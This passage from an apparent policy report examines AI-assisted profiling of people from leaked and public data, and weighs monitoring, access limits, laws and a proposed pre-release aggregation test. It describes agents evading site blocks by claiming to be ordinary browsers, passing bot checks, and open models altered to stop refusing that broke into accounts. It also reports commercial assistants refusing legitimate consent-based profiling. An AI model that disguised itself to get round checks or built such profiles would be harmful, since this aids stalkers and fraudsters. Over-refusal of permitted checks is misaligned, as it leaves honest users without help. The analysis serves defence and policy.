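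Monitoring can reveal a pattern that builds up over weeks. Anthropic reports that in the eight months to August 2026 it disrupted operations in seven areas of misuse, including surveillance and fraud, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. One of these operations was run by the card seller who merged several French leaks. Hussain writes that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media.

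These cases show that monitoring catches some people, but nobody knows what share it misses. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the customer it was stolen from, so closing the account punishes that customer.

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because so few users are criminals. Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million users are building profiles to harm people. A monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be correct. The company then has to read thousands of innocent people's conversations or suspend their accounts without checking. To detect slow aggregation, it also has to keep long records of what each customer asked, and those records would be a valuable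 compilation for a thief.

### Limits on search and lookup tools

Cutting off a model's access to search would reduce profiling from public sources more than any refusal Chen and colleagues measured, because the models found so little without it. Developers can also block their agents from services that search leaked data, and the operators of those services can check who their customers are. We don't know how much blocking these services would help, because nobody has published how much they contributed to the results of Paleka and colleagues. None of these measures would stop an attacker who already has the leaked files, since that attacker doesn't need a search engine or a lookup service.

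Websites can also turn AI agents away. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refused visitors that identified themselves as AI agents. Most of these refusals were not in any published policy, and they disappeared when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser. The sites could not verify the name an agent gave, so in practice they kept out honest agents but not those that lied about their identity.

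Bot checks are meant to catch agents that do not declare themselves. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) studied agents that filled in online surveys. Every agent in its main sample passed a widely used bot check, though one had failed it in the pilot. The study did not involve profiling, but a stalker's agent would face the same kind of check.

### Limits on bulk access

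A platform can cap how many pages or profiles each visitor downloads, which makes it harder to search everyone's posts for a match, as Lermen and colleagues did on Hacker News. A cap offers little protection to someone an attacker has already chosen. Most versions of Chen and colleagues' agent used only 12 to 14 web pages per person, spread over many sites, so the number of pages downloaded from any one site would not be unusual.

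Lermen and colleagues advise platforms to assume that anyone can link pseudonymous accounts to each other and to real people, and to decide what data to share with that in mind. Google's anonymised search records are an example of a cautious release, since d'Entremont and colleagues could identify very few people in them. Google had cut the records into short fragments, which probably helped, although nobody tested the uncut records.

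Websites can also remove details that people do not realise they are publishing. Seven of 49 images that Chen and colleagues' agent collected still carried hidden data such as the creator's name, the camera model or a location, and 15 of 49 PDF files named their author and the software that made them. A platform can strip this information when someone uploads a file, and can stop linking a person's accounts to each other without permission. Neither step affects copies that others have already made, and Chen and colleagues describe AI search services that still showed people's details after those people had deleted the original posts.

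### Legitimate uses of the same abilities

Some legitimate uses require a model that can combine personal records. A breached company needs to read the stolen files to work out whom to warn. Fraud investigators link accounts that criminals try to keep apart, and journalists do the same with shell companies. Marta could protect herself by learning that a shoe order connects her job to her home.

In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, about 80% of volunteers supported this kind of check. The agent showed 75% of the volunteers information that someone had published without their consent. Safeguards can hinder such checks. Lin, Pi and colleagues, in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, report that commercial assistants often refuse requests that resemble unauthorised profiling, and they built their own system for people who had agreed to be profiled. This is the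 opposite of the failure Hussain describes, and an assistant could easily have both, refusing honest people who ask directly while helping others.

爱范儿 reports that 42% of the volunteers in Paleka and colleagues' study thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% thought they should usually help. The other 44% chose neither. Both answers allow for exceptions. The volunteers had seen what an agent could find out about them, so their opinion is better informed than most, but someone trying to trace a fraudster might answer differently.

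Developers could make an exception for people searching for their own data. They could require users to prove that they control an email address and phone number before an agent looks for leaks containing them. This would stop most strangers, but not an abusive partner who can open the victim's inbox. Breach responders and newsrooms would need a different arrangement, such as accounts for vetted organisations, with a log of each search. Vetting tends to favour large institutions over freelance reporters and small charities, who may have equally good reasons to search.

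### What open-weight models change

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it so that it stops refusing, and run it on their own computer, where its developer cannot monitor its use. Shankar (2026), in *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me*, used altered open models to attack his own online accounts. In five hours, about 100 agents broke into five accounts, made 16 attempts to trick people, and found and cross-checked sensitive personal information. They failed to enter his main email, password manager or bank. He used open models partly because commercial ones would not do the work reliably. OpenAI warns customers who try to test themselves this way, so its monitoring detects such attempts even when the user is the only target.

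This is one technically skilled person's experiment, and it did not measure how much the agents gained from combining sources. It does show that someone refused by a commercial service has an alternative. Safeguards on closed models still help if those models are better at aggregation, or if many would-be stalkers give up when a chatbot refuses. Companies that rent out computing power or run open models for customers can also do some monitoring, but not of models on private machines.

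Like leaked data, an open model also can't be recalled once it is released. Its developer therefore has to find problems before release and can't add a filter afterward, as a closed model's developer can.

### Whether developers test for profiling

Two of the main safety frameworks did not list profiling or aggregation among the abilities that trigger extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also covered harmful manipulation.

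Developers sometimes discuss the risk of aggregation in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In the February 2025 card for its deep research product, OpenAI warned that scattered facts about a person can together reveal a great deal, and reported tests of whether the model followed the company's rules on personal data. The tests covered refusals but did not measure how well the model combines records when it agrees to help. No major developer appears to have published such a measurement.

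Most privacy tests for agents check whether an agent reveals data entrusted to it. In one example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to update a hiring manager and included an applicant's background-check record in the email. An agent could pass every such test and still be excellent at joining stolen files for its user.

### What the frontier AI laws cover

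California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk must also come from the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

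Criminals could use AI-built profiles to take $300 from each of four million people, for a total of $1.2 billion. If thousands of gangs were responsible, no single incident would come near the law's threshold, though one huge, fully automated extortion campaign might qualify. Fear and humiliation do not count as property loss. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, which could cover many old leaks, though perhaps not new links between them.

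New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it has much the same gap.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more promising. Companies that sign it must assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which under EU law include privacy and data protection. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread at scale, so small losses to many people could count.

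The definition also requires the risk to come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue that older and open models already profile people well, so its new model adds little. The company makes this judgement first, and regulators would struggle to challenge it without measurements of aggregation uplift.

### A pre-release test of aggregation uplift

According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want developers to assess a model's ability to carry out invasive investigations before releasing it, as they do with cyberattacks. Developers can run a model with its safeguards off, and they cannot fix a problem in an open model after releasing it.

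The test would also be cheap, since the 416 agent runs needed to detect a 10-point aggregation uplift would cost about $8,300 at $20 each. The study by d'Entremont and colleagues, which Alphabet paid for, is a precedent for letting outsiders do the work.

The main argument against the test is that developers may not know how to fix a model that scores high. A developer can train a model to withhold instructions for making a pathogen, which few customers need. But lawyers, doctors and accountants pay for models that combine facts from several documents, and a model that could not do this would be much less useful. There is also no obvious score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. A developer might also treat a low score as proof of safety when the invented leaks in the test were just harder to piece together than real ones.

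Before deciding whether to release a new model, a developer should compare it with an open model that attackers can already download, as well as with older tools. If the new model scores 60% on the test and the best open model scores 57%, withholding the new one would protect almost nobody.

These objections count strongly against using the score to block a release, but much less against measuring and publishing it. If aggregation uplift rose from 20 points to 40 between two versions of a model, the developer could still release the new version but watch more closely for accounts that process large files of personal records, or block its agents from using leak-search services. The test is worth $8,300 only if the developer would take steps like these in response to the result.
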